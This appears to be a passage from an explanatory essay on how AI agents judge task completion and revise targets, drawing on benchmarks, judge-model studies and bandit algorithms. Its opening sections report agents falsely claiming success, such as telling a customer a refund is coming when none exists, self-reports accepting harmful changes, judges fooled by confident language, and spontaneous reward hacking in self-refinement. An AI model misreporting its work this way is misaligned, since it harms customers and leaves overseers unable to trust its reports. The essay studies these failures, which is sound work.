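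The corresponding failure at a help desk is an agent telling a customer that her $686 refund is on its way when the database has no record of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the final state of a database shows whether the agent succeeded. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those, which is 36 percent of the failures and about 6 percent of all runs. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

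False success also varied by task, making up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims to someone who can verify them, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because only one domain allowed such checks and it contained just 15 cases.

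A second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents carry out tasks in personal apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of the failed runs that had a recorded verdict. These were older models such as GPT-4o, and the figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success.

Some newer agents judge their own success more accurately. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control a robot and decide from camera images, the robot's state and contact feedback whether they had completed a task. An independent program checked their claims without showing them its verdict. GPT-6 Astra ended 72 of its 75 attempts by declaring an outcome, compared with 63 and 54 for two configurations of Claude Opus 5. It also ended with a correct assessment more often, including in attempts where it had failed. Agents can't always observe the outcome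 this directly, however. A help-desk agent, for example, usually can't see whether the customer's printer works.

### Adding a judge model

Models that check an agent's work can have trouble detecting false successes. Advani gave five judge models a sample of the tau2-bench runs and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving it the full task specification, including requirements the agent had not seen, left the score at 0.63.

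The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion. A far simpler program, trained on the words and word pairs in the agents' closing messages, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. If staff could review only a tenth of the runs, this program would direct them to 72 percent of the false successes, and the best judge to 13 percent. But half of the program's warnings would be false alarms, and it performed considerably worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and applied it to retail. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores are out of date. Newer judges may well make better use of the record of tool calls, which these judges were also given.

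Judges can also be too cautious. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a judge received a software issue, the agent's current patch, and the command and output of a test that the patch had passed. The judge was the same model as the agent, but with a fresh context. It asked the agent to continue on 160 of 272 patches that already passed a set of hidden tests. The agents did no better when asked directly whether they were ready to submit, saying they were in only 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases. A rule that counted passing tests made better decisions than the judge or the agents. Excess caution wastes work, which is usually less harmful than a false success, although every extra edit also gives the agent a chance to break something.

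An older experiment shows how repeated use can make a reasonably accurate judge unreliable. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model revises its work in response to criticism from a model, often another copy of itself. The experiment started with 23 college application essays. One copy of GPT-3.5 graded an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, another rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Human annotators with a background in the humanities graded the same essays by the same written criteria. Each essay had three annotators, none of whom saw more than one version of it.

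The judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. As the rewriting went on, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. No training took place during the experiment, so the gap came entirely from the exchange of text.

Pan and colleagues also had a copy of the judge score each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the active judge's scores and the human scores was clear when judge and author saw the same number of previous rounds, but statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect, with human scores rising again in the later rounds. Both models are now outdated, but the finding about shared context is still a reason not to show a judge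 the conversation that produced the work.

### One agent under three evaluators

A fresh and capable judge still cannot use evidence it does not have. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* by keeping the agent and its task the same and changing only the evaluator. The agent edited a web page, its marketing text and the steps of the sign-up process to get as many simulated visitors as possible to sign up. Their probability of signing up depended on whether the page had a clear prompt to sign up, how large the page was, how many steps the process had and how long the text was.

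In each cycle the agent proposed a change. If the evaluator accepted it, it became part of the live page; otherwise it was undone. A separate monitor recorded the effect of every change on sign-ups, including the rejected ones. The same simulated visitors returned each time, so chance could not make an improvement look like a decline, as it can with samples of real customers. The simulator ran on a separate network, and Park and Choi confirmed before each run that the agent could not reach it.

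The first evaluator accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and described the edit as an improvement. The second was a judge model stronger than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions. The third accepted a change only if the number of sign-ups rose. Each evaluator was used in three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles across all three.

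The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cases, but sign-ups fell or stayed the same in 56 percent of them. The next table adds a fourth row for a later variant of the outside evaluator.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Non-improvements accepted | Real improvements rejected | Highest live sign-ups (mean) | Final sign-ups (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 18 | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
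| Judge model | 9 | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Sign-up count | 8 | 0%, by definition | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |
| Sign-up count, verdict only | 9 | 0%, by definition | 0% | 110.0 | 110.0 |

All the runs began at about 33 sign-ups and improved a lot in the first cycle, when there were still obvious faults to fix. In the first run that used the agent's own report as feedback, removing two unnecessary steps raised sign-ups from 33 to 47, a new headline and a clear prompt to sign up raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added reassuring text about other users, which lowered sign-ups by 6, an email field on the landing page, which lowered them by 1, and a testimonial from a named customer, which lowered them by 6. It reported each of these changes as an improvement and the evaluator accepted them all, so the agent's record showed six successes in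 a row even though sign-ups had fallen to 91 by the end of the run.

The judge prevented some of this damage, but it also accepted a harmful change and rejected helpful ones. It accepted a restyled opening section with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, although they raised sign-ups by 15 and 16. Its reasons were mostly sensible by the usual standards of web design. It could work out the size of the page and the length of the text, but it had no information about how strongly visitors responded to either. Park and Choi had set up a test that could count against their own thesis. It predicted that the share of accepted changes that were not improvements would differ by no more than five percentage points between a strong judge and the outside evaluator. Of the changes the judge accepted, 44 percent were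 not improvements.

They also gave the same evaluators a control task in which the page itself contained the evidence. The agent had to meet five requirements, including a form with an email field, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge made no errors when it received the complete files, the exact changes, and its earlier verdicts. In an earlier version that cut its input short, 17 percent of the changes it accepted were not improvements. The agent's own report was still useless, as half of the changes accepted on that basis did nothing. The comparison with the main task is imperfect because the bad changes here were harmless additions to a page that already met the requirements, while those in the main task reduced sign-ups. Still, it is good evidence that the judge's errors came largely from missing information.

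The outside evaluator might also have helped the agent think of better changes by telling it how many sign-ups each one gained or lost. Park and Choi tested this with a verdict-only variant, in which the evaluator told the agent only whether each change was accepted or rejected. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent received the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping bad changes off the live page, though three runs are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from giving the agent the numbers.

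The outside evaluator was guaranteed a perfect record because it accepts a change only when sign-ups rise, and the study defines an error as accepting a change when they don't. The other two evaluators' error rates were measured, but on a small sample. Only eight changes in the judge's runs were real improvements, so a different verdict on one of these would have moved its rejection rate by 12.5 percentage points. The final scores are uncertain too. One run under the outside evaluator ended at 92, barely above the 91 of the run described earlier.

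Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error after registering the study. The original counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that standard all three evaluators had an error rate of zero on the main task. The new definition also counts accepted changes that reduce sign-ups. This is surely more sensible, but a definition chosen after registration deserves less confidence. They disclose the change, report results under both definitions and call the study a pilot. The study used one agent model, one judge model and one open-ended task.

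The most serious objection is that Park and Choi also built the simulator, and they gave it visitors who were put off by decorative additions. The judge might have done well with other visitors. Park and Choi reply that research on real online experiments has found a similar pattern. By some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts considered promising failed to improve the metric or made it worse. This makes a gap between how promising a change looks and how well it works credible, but the size of the gap in this study still depends on the simulator.

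The idea for the experiment came from a real web service, where an agent had run for six weeks and judged its own cycles by whether they produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After the operators had an outside check of those figures judge the cycles instead, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. One uncontrolled case can't establish the cause, but it shows that the problem occurs outside a simulator.

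### A sign-up that may be worth nothing

In one case, the judge rejected a change that removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, objecting that it would inflate the count with unverified sign-ups. The simulator recorded seven more sign-ups without the step, so the study lists the rejection as an error. By most commercial standards, the judge had a point, because some of those additional users may have mistyped their address or never intended to use the service.

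The run that rose from 33 sign-ups to 104 and then fell to 91 included a similar change. The last nine sign-ups before the peak came from removing a verification step. If those nine were worthless, the page was at its best one cycle earlier, at 95. The outside evaluator would also have accepted the change. It had direct access to the number of sign-ups, but the company presumably wants users, and sign-ups are a proxy for users just as closed tickets are a proxy for solved problems.

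Park and Choi acknowledge this and suggest adjusting the count for quality or using several measures together. The case also suggests that judge models can be useful in a way their average error rate doesn't show. Although the judge could not predict how visitors would respond, it could recognise a poor reason for a number to rise. Because an outside measurement and a judge fail in different ways here, it is worth having a person review cases where they disagree.

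Real metrics are also slower and noisier than simulated ones. The rule that a change must raise the number worked in the simulator because the same visitors came back each time and responded immediately. Park and Choi note that this rule can reject true improvements with real users, and they propose using an estimated range instead of a single figure to decide whether to accept a change.

### How agent products decide that a goal is met

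Current products differ mainly in which model judges progress and what it reads. In Codex, the model that does the work also decides whether the work is finished. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes the text of a goal as both the starting instruction and the criterion for completion. According to OpenAI's guide to goals, the model may mark a goal complete only after comparing it with concrete evidence such as test results, logs or changed files, and only the user or the system can pause or clear a goal. Requiring the model to check evidence before reporting on its own work should help, but the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests also had evidence available that their reading was incomplete.

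Claude Code leaves the decision to its separate judge model, by default a version of Haiku. Because the judge receives only the conversation, Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can show have been met. A good condition includes one measurable end state, how the agent should prove it, and anything that must not change, such as the other test files. "All tests in this folder pass" works well because the test results appear in the conversation. "Customers are satisfied" would leave the judge in the same position as the judge on Park and Choi's main task. A user who needs a firmer check can use a script that runs after every turn and determines whether the agent may stop.

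Anthropic also offers a stricter arrangement for agents it hosts. The user writes a rubric listing criteria for the finished product, and a grader scores each criterion separately. The grader works in its own context window, and Anthropic's *Outcomes* adds that the grader cannot see the agent's reasoning. This separation should protect the grader from the shared history that inflated the essay scores in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* warns that vague criteria lead to noisy grades, and recommends wording such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". The agent gets three rounds by default and at most 20.

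Software frameworks leave more of this choice to the developer. Mastra's *Goals*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, describes a judge model that gives the conversation a 1 if the goal is met and a 0 otherwise. The sample code uses a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do the work and the much smaller GPT-5 mini to judge it. If the developer names no judge, the framework scores nothing. Developers can also replace the judge with their own scoring program, which could in principle query a customer database. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a coding-agent framework that offers a choice between the agent's own assessment, an independent one and a combination of the two.

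Claude Code has no fixed limit on turns or time, so a user who wants one has to write it into the condition. Mastra and Codex can stop work on a goal that has used up a set budget, and they record this separately from completion. Mastra marks the goal as paused, while Codex stops substantive work and summarises its progress. The distinction matters because an owner who mistakes a stopped goal for a completed one will set the next target on a false belief about what was achieved.

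Help-desk products have to deal with customers who never write back. According to its help pages, Zendesk, a large supplier of customer-service software, has a language model read each conversation and decide whether the agent satisfied the request. A conversation that passes counts against the automated resolutions in the client's plan, so Zendesk's model also determines how much of the plan the client has used. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) introduced separate categories for "Contained" and "Verified" resolutions.

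Some signs of failure are easy to record. Zendesk treats a conversation as unresolved if the customer asks for a callback, fills in a contact form or replies that they still need help. Silence is harder to interpret, because satisfied and exasperated customers may both leave without comment. In the older version of Zendesk's web chat, a session ends after 72 hours without activity or as soon as the customer closes the browser tab.

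Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes "hard" resolutions, which usually require the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, from "soft" ones, which require only that the customer leaves without asking for more help. Hard resolutions are better evidence but cover fewer people. Even then, a customer may confirm too early, for example after reading that her refund is on its way but before finding out that it never arrives.

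According to a post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), Intercom stops counting a conversation as resolved if the customer reopens it, but not if the customer gives up on the chat and sends an email three days later. The company would then record a solved problem in one system and a new complaint in another.

### Matching the signal to the task

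If the finished work shows whether the task succeeded, as with code that must compile or a document that must cover certain points, tests should decide whatever a program can check. A judge model can assess the rest against explicit criteria, preferably without seeing the agent's reasoning. The control task supports this arrangement, and the results in *Done, But Still Working* suggest letting the tests overrule the judge when its verdict is only that more checking is needed.

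If success depends on how people or other systems respond, the company should assess progress by measuring that response, and the agent should have no way to alter the measurement. A judge can still look for harmful changes before the measurement arrives, and can object when the number improves for a doubtful reason. For writing and other matters of taste, human ratings are the standard. They are slow and expensive, so a judge can score the work between human ratings, as long as people regularly rate a random sample. The company should compare the judge's scores with the human ratings over time, because the judge in the essay experiment agreed with the humans only at first.

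The agent's own report is useful for finding evidence, such as which test it ran or which account it changed, but it should never be the only basis for a verdict. The rate of progress can help decide whether to continue, change the plan or ask the owner, but it doesn't show whether the work is finished. It has to be measured over an interval long enough to distinguish a real change from noise.

At the help desk, a script could check the account records every evening for each refund or password reset that the agent claims to have made. A judge model could read the remaining conversations and pass doubtful ones to staff, who would also phone a random sample of customers. The company would judge progress mainly by the share of customers who do not contact it again through any channel within seven days. The first day's result arrives on the eighth day, so any earlier change of target has to be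 based on the faster signals, and the company should treat that change as provisional.

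## Setting the next target after success or failure

Even a provisional target has to be a specific number. Suppose the help-desk agent has a target of 70 tickets a day and closes 50 a day for three days. Two simple rules for setting the next target from this record would move it in opposite directions.

### Following performance or catching up

The adaptive rule moves the target part of the way towards the latest result:

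new target = α × latest performance + (1 − α) × old target.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target moves toward the agent's latest result. At 0 the target never changes, and at 1 it equals the previous day's result. With α = 0.3, a target of 70 tickets falls to 64 after the first day (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 70), then to 59.8 and 56.9. The shortfall shrinks from 20 tickets to about 7, although the agent has closed exactly 50 every day.

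The catch-up rule divides the remaining work by the remaining time. After three days, 550 tickets and seven days are left, so the new target is 550/7, or about 79 tickets a day. The table shows the targets each rule sets if the agent never improves.

| After day | Tickets closed that day | Adaptive target | Catch-up target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 64.0 | 72.2 |
| 2 | 50 | 59.8 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 50 | 56.9 | 78.6 |
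| 5 | 50 | 53.4 | 90.0 |
| 7 | 50 | 51.6 | 116.7 |
| 9 | 50 | 50.8 | 250.0 |

The adaptive rule sets a target that is close to a forecast. The target is a weighted average of the original target and the daily results, in which recent days count most, so it gradually approaches the agent's actual performance. The catch-up rule sets a requirement, whether or not the agent can meet it. On the ninth evening, it requires 250 tickets in one day, five times the agent's daily record.

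The adaptive rule suits work in which a shortfall doesn't have to be made up later. If a help desk wants 90 percent of its answers to be correct and manages 85 percent today, it doesn't need to reach 95 percent tomorrow. The catch-up rule suits a fixed total with a deadline, as long as the required pace is feasible. The 700 tickets are a fixed total, and the customers behind the last 550 are still waiting even if the target is lowered. The company therefore needs the catch-up figure as the requirement, with a forecast beside it. If the adaptive figure replaces the requirement, the agent has in effect extended the deadline without asking the company.

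*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a more careful catch-up rule for an agent that aims for an acceptable range of total results instead of the highest possible total. After each action, the agent sets a new target range for the situation it has ended up in. It chooses these ranges so that, on average over the possible outcomes, what it has just received plus what it still aims for stays within the original range. Each new range must also be reachable from that situation by known ways of acting. The plain catch-up rule lacks this second condition, so it can set a target of 250 tickets for the last day.

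The adaptive rule also has a variant that tracks changes in performance instead of its level. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, uses it to simulate managers who look for better ways of running an organisation. The target is now the improvement that a new option must promise:

new improvement target = α × latest change in performance + (1 − α) × old improvement target.

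Because performance can fall, the improvement target can be negative. Suppose the help desk starts with a target of 0, meaning that closures must not fall, and closures then drop from 50 a day to 40. With α = 0.5, the value in Wall's simulation, the new target is −5. If closures now fall by four every day, the target rises to −4.5, then −4.25, and continues towards −4, so each further decline counts as satisfactory.

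### The same conflict in people

Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about how people set their next goal after success or failure. Control theory, the feedback account of Carver and Scheier, predicts that people who fall behind will set a higher subgoal to restore their rate of progress, and that people who get ahead will ease off. Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory predicts that success encourages people to try something harder because it strengthens self-efficacy, their belief that they can reach a goal, while failure weakens that belief and leads them to set an easier goal.

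Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies in *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?* They found that people generally raised or kept their goals after success and lowered them after failure. The gap between performance and goal correlated with the size of the revision at r = .51 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), with individual results ranging from .08 to .83. People revised their goals less after failure than after success, and the relationship was stronger when feedback showed the goal alongside the performance.

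Self-efficacy explained part of the effect in several of the studies. In one experiment with anagrams, positive feedback raised people's confidence, which predicted higher goals, while negative feedback did the opposite. High self-efficacy also seemed to make people keep their goals after failure, but only two of the four studies that tested this found it.

A correlation of .51 measures how consistently revisions follow the gap, not how large they are, so it does not mean that people use an α of about one half. Someone who always moved their goal by a tenth of the gap would produce a correlation of 1.

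The figure may also be too high, as Theobald and colleagues point out, because the old goal enters both sides of the comparison. The gap is performance minus the old goal, and the revision is the new goal minus the old goal, so an unusually high old goal lowers both. Even if performance, old goal and new goal were unrelated numbers with the same spread, the gap and the revision would correlate at .5. In practice the three are related, and experiments that assigned people success or failure feedback found an effect in the same direction as the review, so the direction of the finding is much more certain than its size.

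Theobald and colleagues propose that each theory applies to a different kind of task. Control theory should apply when subgoals add up to a fixed total. A student who has to summarise 70 pages in ten days and finishes ten on the first day can plan fewer for the next, while one who falls short has to plan more. Social cognitive theory should apply when there is no fixed total. A student learning French who planned 30 words a day and learned 20 can reasonably plan fewer tomorrow, since no particular number of words completes the task.

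The same distinction separates the catch-up rule from the adaptive rule, and it holds arithmetically whether or not people follow it. There is little evidence that they do. Only three of the studies looked at goals that add up to a total, and one of those did not examine subgoals. In a 1982 study by Campion and Lord, many students who had missed their desired grade on one test aimed higher on the next. When they lowered their goal for the whole course, it was usually after repeated failure.

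People's behaviour can suggest what a designer should consider, such as whether there is a fixed total and whether a failure is the first or the fifth. It doesn't show which value of α would work well for software or what a language model will do when asked to choose its own target. The review did not examine whether revising a goal improves performance, and almost all the participants in the studies were university students.

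*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models choose which goal to pursue, though not how high they set it. In each turn of a game, players chose one of six potions and guessed the ingredients in its unknown recipe. The 175 human players gradually explored the potions, each in their own way. Most of the five models either kept making one potion they had already solved or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason step by step or to act like the student participants helped only a little. Even Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, differed from people. A designer who lets a model set its own targets should therefore test that model rather than assume it will adjust them as a person would.

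### Targets that decide when to stop looking

A target can also tell an agent when to stop searching for a better method. Satisficing algorithms, named after Simon's idea of a good-enough choice, explore until an option beats the target and then stay with it. One such algorithm is risk-sensitive satisficing, which Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) analyse in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*. It gives each option a value,

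value = n × (E − R),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, E is the average reward so far, and R is the target. The agent always picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose one option has an average of 0.4 after seven trials and another has 0.6 after two. If the target is 0.7, both fall short, and their values are −2.1 and −0.2. The agent picks the second option, which it has hardly tried and which might still turn out to be good enough. If the target is 0.3, both options are good enough, and their values are 0.7 and 0.6. The agent stays with the first option because it has more evidence that this one meets the target. The formula therefore makes the agent explore more when its options fall short of the target than when they meet it.

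The rule works because each time the agent picks an option, that option's value changes by p − R on average, where p is its true probability of success and R is the target. An option below the target tends to lose value as the agent picks it, until another option overtakes it. An option above the target tends to gain value, so the agent keeps picking it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one option is above the target, the agent eventually picks only options above it.

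An option that meets the target may still be far from the best. The usual measure of the difference is regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. If the best way of answering tickets solves 80 percent of problems and the agent uses one that solves 60 percent for 100 tickets, its regret is 20 solved problems. Without advance knowledge of the options, an agent's regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials. Under risk-sensitive satisficing, regret stays below a fixed limit if the target is midway between the expected rewards of the best and second-best options. The proof involves some approximations, but regret also stayed below the limit in simulations. The main difficulty is that designers seldom know that midpoint.

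If no option can reach the target, every option loses value whenever the agent picks it, and the agent never settles on one. With the same two methods and a target of 100 percent, the first method falls short by 0.2 and the second by 0.4, so their values stay level with each other only if the agent uses the first twice as often. In the long run, one ticket in three gets the worse method, even after it has become clear which method is better. The agent therefore solves about 20 fewer problems in every 300 tickets than it would by always using the better method.

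*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) tested whether adjusting the target would help. The simulations used eight options with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and an initial target of 1.0, which practically no option could reach. Averaged over 1,000 runs, regret rose linearly when the target stayed fixed. The agent that adjusted its target had lower regret than both the fixed-target agent and a competing satisficing algorithm.

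The adjusted target depends on how much evidence the agent has against the other options. Let g be the best average so far, r the average of a rival option, and n the number of times the agent has tried the rival. The rival then sets an upper limit on the target:

limit = g + (g − r) × τ/(1 − τ), where τ = e^(−nD).

D measures how poorly the rival's results would fit a true success rate as high as g. If g is 0.6 and r is 0.4, D is about 0.08. After five trials of the rival, the limit is 1.0, so the original target stands. Five trials are too few to show that the rival is worse. The limit falls to about 0.65 after 20 trials and about 0.60 after 50. With several rivals, the agent uses the highest limit. Each calculation starts from the original target, so the target can recover if a rival begins to do better. The adaptive rule gives the original 70 tickets less weight every day.

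The proof of limited regret does not cover this version. It can be extended to a moving target that ends up between the best and second-best options, but the adjusted target is not guaranteed to end up there. Shinriki and colleagues tested this version only with rewards of 0 or 1 and success rates that never changed.

As in the mortar experiments, the agent lowered its target, but the standard for judging the agent stayed the same, because regret is always measured against the best available option. The help-desk agent could likewise accept that no method solves more than 80 percent of problems and stop trying other methods, while the company still counts the remaining 20 percent as unsolved.

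A single agent can hold a fixed overall target and a moving local one. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, built one that calculates a target for each situation:

local target = β × overall target + (1 − β) × best value the agent knows of there.

Here β is the agent's recent shortfall as a share of the overall target. In one test, the overall target was to balance a pole on a cart for 195 time steps. An agent that averages 39 steps has a β of 0.8, so its local target stays high and it explores widely. Once it averages 195, β is 0, and it uses the best action it has found. The agent learned faster than standard methods in this test and did better than they did in a navigation task with a single hard-to-reach reward. But if the overall target were impossible, β would never reach 0 and the agent would keep exploring.

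### Recognising a bad target in the log

To judge whether an agent is adjusting its target well, a reviewer needs to see the original target, each new target, the performance that led to it and the reason for the change. The reviewer will miss most failures if the log records only the current gap between performance and target.

A sliding target falls towards performance that is flat or getting worse, so the recorded gap shrinks without any improvement. The systems analyst Donella Meadows called this drift to low performance and warned that it reinforces itself. Suppose an agent eases off as it nears its target and always reaches 90 percent of it. With α = 0.3, each update lowers the target by only 3 percent, which looks harmless on its own, but after 30 updates a target of 70 has fallen to 28. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* treats drifting performance figures as a clue that past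 results are setting the target, rather than an outside standard such as customer requirements.

Meadows recommends keeping goals absolute, even when results are disappointing. This stops the slide, but an agent with an impossible target will search forever. A floor is a reasonable compromise. For example, the company could let the agent move its daily target freely above 65 but require it to ask before going lower. The floor has to be based on what customers need, since one based on last month's average would slide as well.

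Targets often start to escalate after a lucky result. Suppose the agent normally closes 50 tickets, has a target of 50, and one day closes 90 because most of them are password resets. With α = 0.3, the target rises to 62. The next day the agent closes 50 again, and the log records a shortfall of 12 although nothing has got worse. Typically, the target jumps after one unusual day, and the agent then repeatedly misses it while performing as usual. Always setting the next target to the best result so far is worse, because the target never comes down after a lucky result.

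Slower updates reduce the effect of luck. If daily results vary independently around a steady average with a standard deviation of 8 tickets, the adaptive target varies with a standard deviation of 8 × √(α/(2 − α)), which is 3.4 tickets when α is 0.3 and 1.8 when α is 0.1. But slower updates also delay the response to a real change. When α is 0.1, the target takes six or seven days of a ten-day job to move halfway to a new level, compared with two days when α is 0.3.

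*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) combines slow updates with bounds. Several agents learn side by side from noisy results, and each has a target that follows the adaptive rule between a lower and an upper limit. The target changes more slowly than the agent's choice of actions. For instance, if the agent adjusts its choices with a step size of 0.1, the target's step size α could be 0.01. The slow updates filter out much of the noise and give the agent time to find better actions before the target adapts to poor ones.

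An oscillating target repeatedly rises and falls, often because results arrive late or depend on what other agents are doing. In Wall's simulation, four managers each made three yes-or-no decisions, slightly misjudged their options, and learned of one another's choices one period late. The improvement targets soon settled close to zero when the managers' decisions did not affect one another, but swung noticeably above and below zero when they did. At a medium level of interaction, the organisations changed their arrangements in 60 percent of periods and ended at 86 percent of the best possible performance. Managers who accepted any improvement and looked at only two options at a time made changes in 11 percent of periods and ended at 89 percent.

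Moving targets were probably not the main cause of this instability. The managers with adjustable targets also widened their search when they were dissatisfied. A third group had a fixed target but looked at six options at a time, and it did worst, making changes in 84 percent of periods and ending at 75 percent. Slower target updates may therefore not be enough when several agents share a queue. Changing one agent's methods at a time, and waiting for the results before changing the next, should also help.

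An agent that never settles on a method keeps rotating through the same ones without reaching the target. Healthy exploration looks similar at first, but the agent gradually comes to use one method most. If each method's share of attempts stays constant long after one has proved best, the target is probably out of reach, and either the agent needs a lower threshold for ending its search or the owner needs to reconsider the goal.

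Requiring repeated evidence guards against both sliding and escalation, but counting failures alone is a weak test. An agent whose target equals its usual output will miss by chance on about half of all days, and there is a 51 percent chance that it will miss three days in a row at some point in ten days. A better rule also considers the size of the misses. If results usually vary by about 8 tickets, three shortfalls of 20 are strong evidence, while three shortfalls of 2 show very little.

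While the agent waits for evidence, the pace needed to finish the 700 tickets rises from 70 a day to 79 by the third evening. The agent should therefore warn the company about the delay as soon as the pattern is visible, even if it is too early to change the target.

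## Letting the agent choose its own practice goals

An agent can also choose what to practise. Before the help-desk agent answers real customers, the company might adjust the model's weights by reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated tickets. Some rule has to select those tickets, and letting the model choose may work poorly. In the potion game of Molinaro and colleagues, some models kept making a potion they had already solved.

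### Why practice needs both successes and failures

Many systems now train language models by having them attempt the same task several times. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group and makes the better ones more likely. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the probability of such an uninformative group as

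pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the probability is below 1 percent for a task the model solves half the time. It is 43 percent at a solve rate (the share of attempts that succeed) of 10 percent, and 66 percent at 95 percent. An impossible task never teaches the model anything. Larger groups help with hard tasks, but a task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts needs groups about ten times as large as one it solves once in a hundred.

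### Learning progress

A middling solve rate shows that a task gives the algorithm something to compare. It doesn't show that practice makes the model any better at the task. Learning progress is the improvement in the solve rate that further practice would bring. Nobody can measure this in advance, so most systems substitute the recent change:

learning progress ≈ solve rate now − solve rate a while ago.

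Suppose the help-desk agent can practise three kinds of ticket.

| Practice goal | Earlier solve rate | Solve rate now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain outages at an outside supplier | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Settle billing disputes | 35% | 60% | 25 points |
| Reset passwords | 95% | 95% | 0 |

If the agent picked the hardest goal, it would choose the outages, where it fails nine times in ten and will keep failing because it can't see the supplier's systems. If it picked the most novel goal, it might well choose the outages too, because each one produces error messages it has never seen, though these don't help it with the next outage. If it picked the goal with the most learning progress, it would choose the billing disputes. Once it had mastered them and its solve rate levelled off, its learning progress on them would fall to zero and it would move on.

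Choosing the goal whose solve rate is closest to 50 percent would also pick billing disputes here, and it requires no earlier measurement. The two rules differ on tasks where the agent can only guess. If the agent must say which of two couriers lost a parcel and the ticket contains no clue, its solve rate will stay at 50 percent however long it practises. The agent would keep practising this task under the 50 percent rule but drop it under the learning-progress rule.

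But learning progress is harder to measure. With 20 attempts per solve rate, the standard error of the 25-point rise is about 15 points, and even with 100 attempts it is 7. A goal the agent has never practised also shows no recent progress, even if the agent could learn it quickly, so some practice has to go to goals picked at random.

### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

Measuring every solve rate twice becomes impractical with thousands of goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had a language-model agent predict its own progress instead. They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text game whose goals range from picking up an object to growing plants, then herbivores, then carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80 percent were impossible because something necessary was missing, such as water for growing plants. Only about 25 goals (0.1 percent) involved carnivores. The agent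 had 500,000 practice episodes, so choosing goals at random would have given each one about 20 attempts and used 400,000 episodes on impossible goals.

MAGELLAN adds a second network, built on a copy of the agent's language model, that predicts the agent's chance of success at a given goal. This network learns from the results of recent attempts. The system also stores older versions of the network and estimates learning progress as the difference between the current prediction and an older one. Because the network represents similar goals in similar ways, one attempt can update its predictions for many goals.

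The system ignores the sign of the difference, so the agent also practices goals it is forgetting. The system picks some goals at random and the rest in proportion to the estimates, with the random share falling from 100 to 20 percent during training. Of the three kinds of help-desk ticket, billing disputes would eventually get about 87 percent of the practice.

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, keeping a separate record for each goal, and keeping records for categories drawn up by experts. Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert categories to reach a 90 percent success rate on every type of goal. The method with expert categories learned faster, but the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the agent could quickly dismiss. A company that already knew which goals were impossible would have much less need for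 MAGELLAN.

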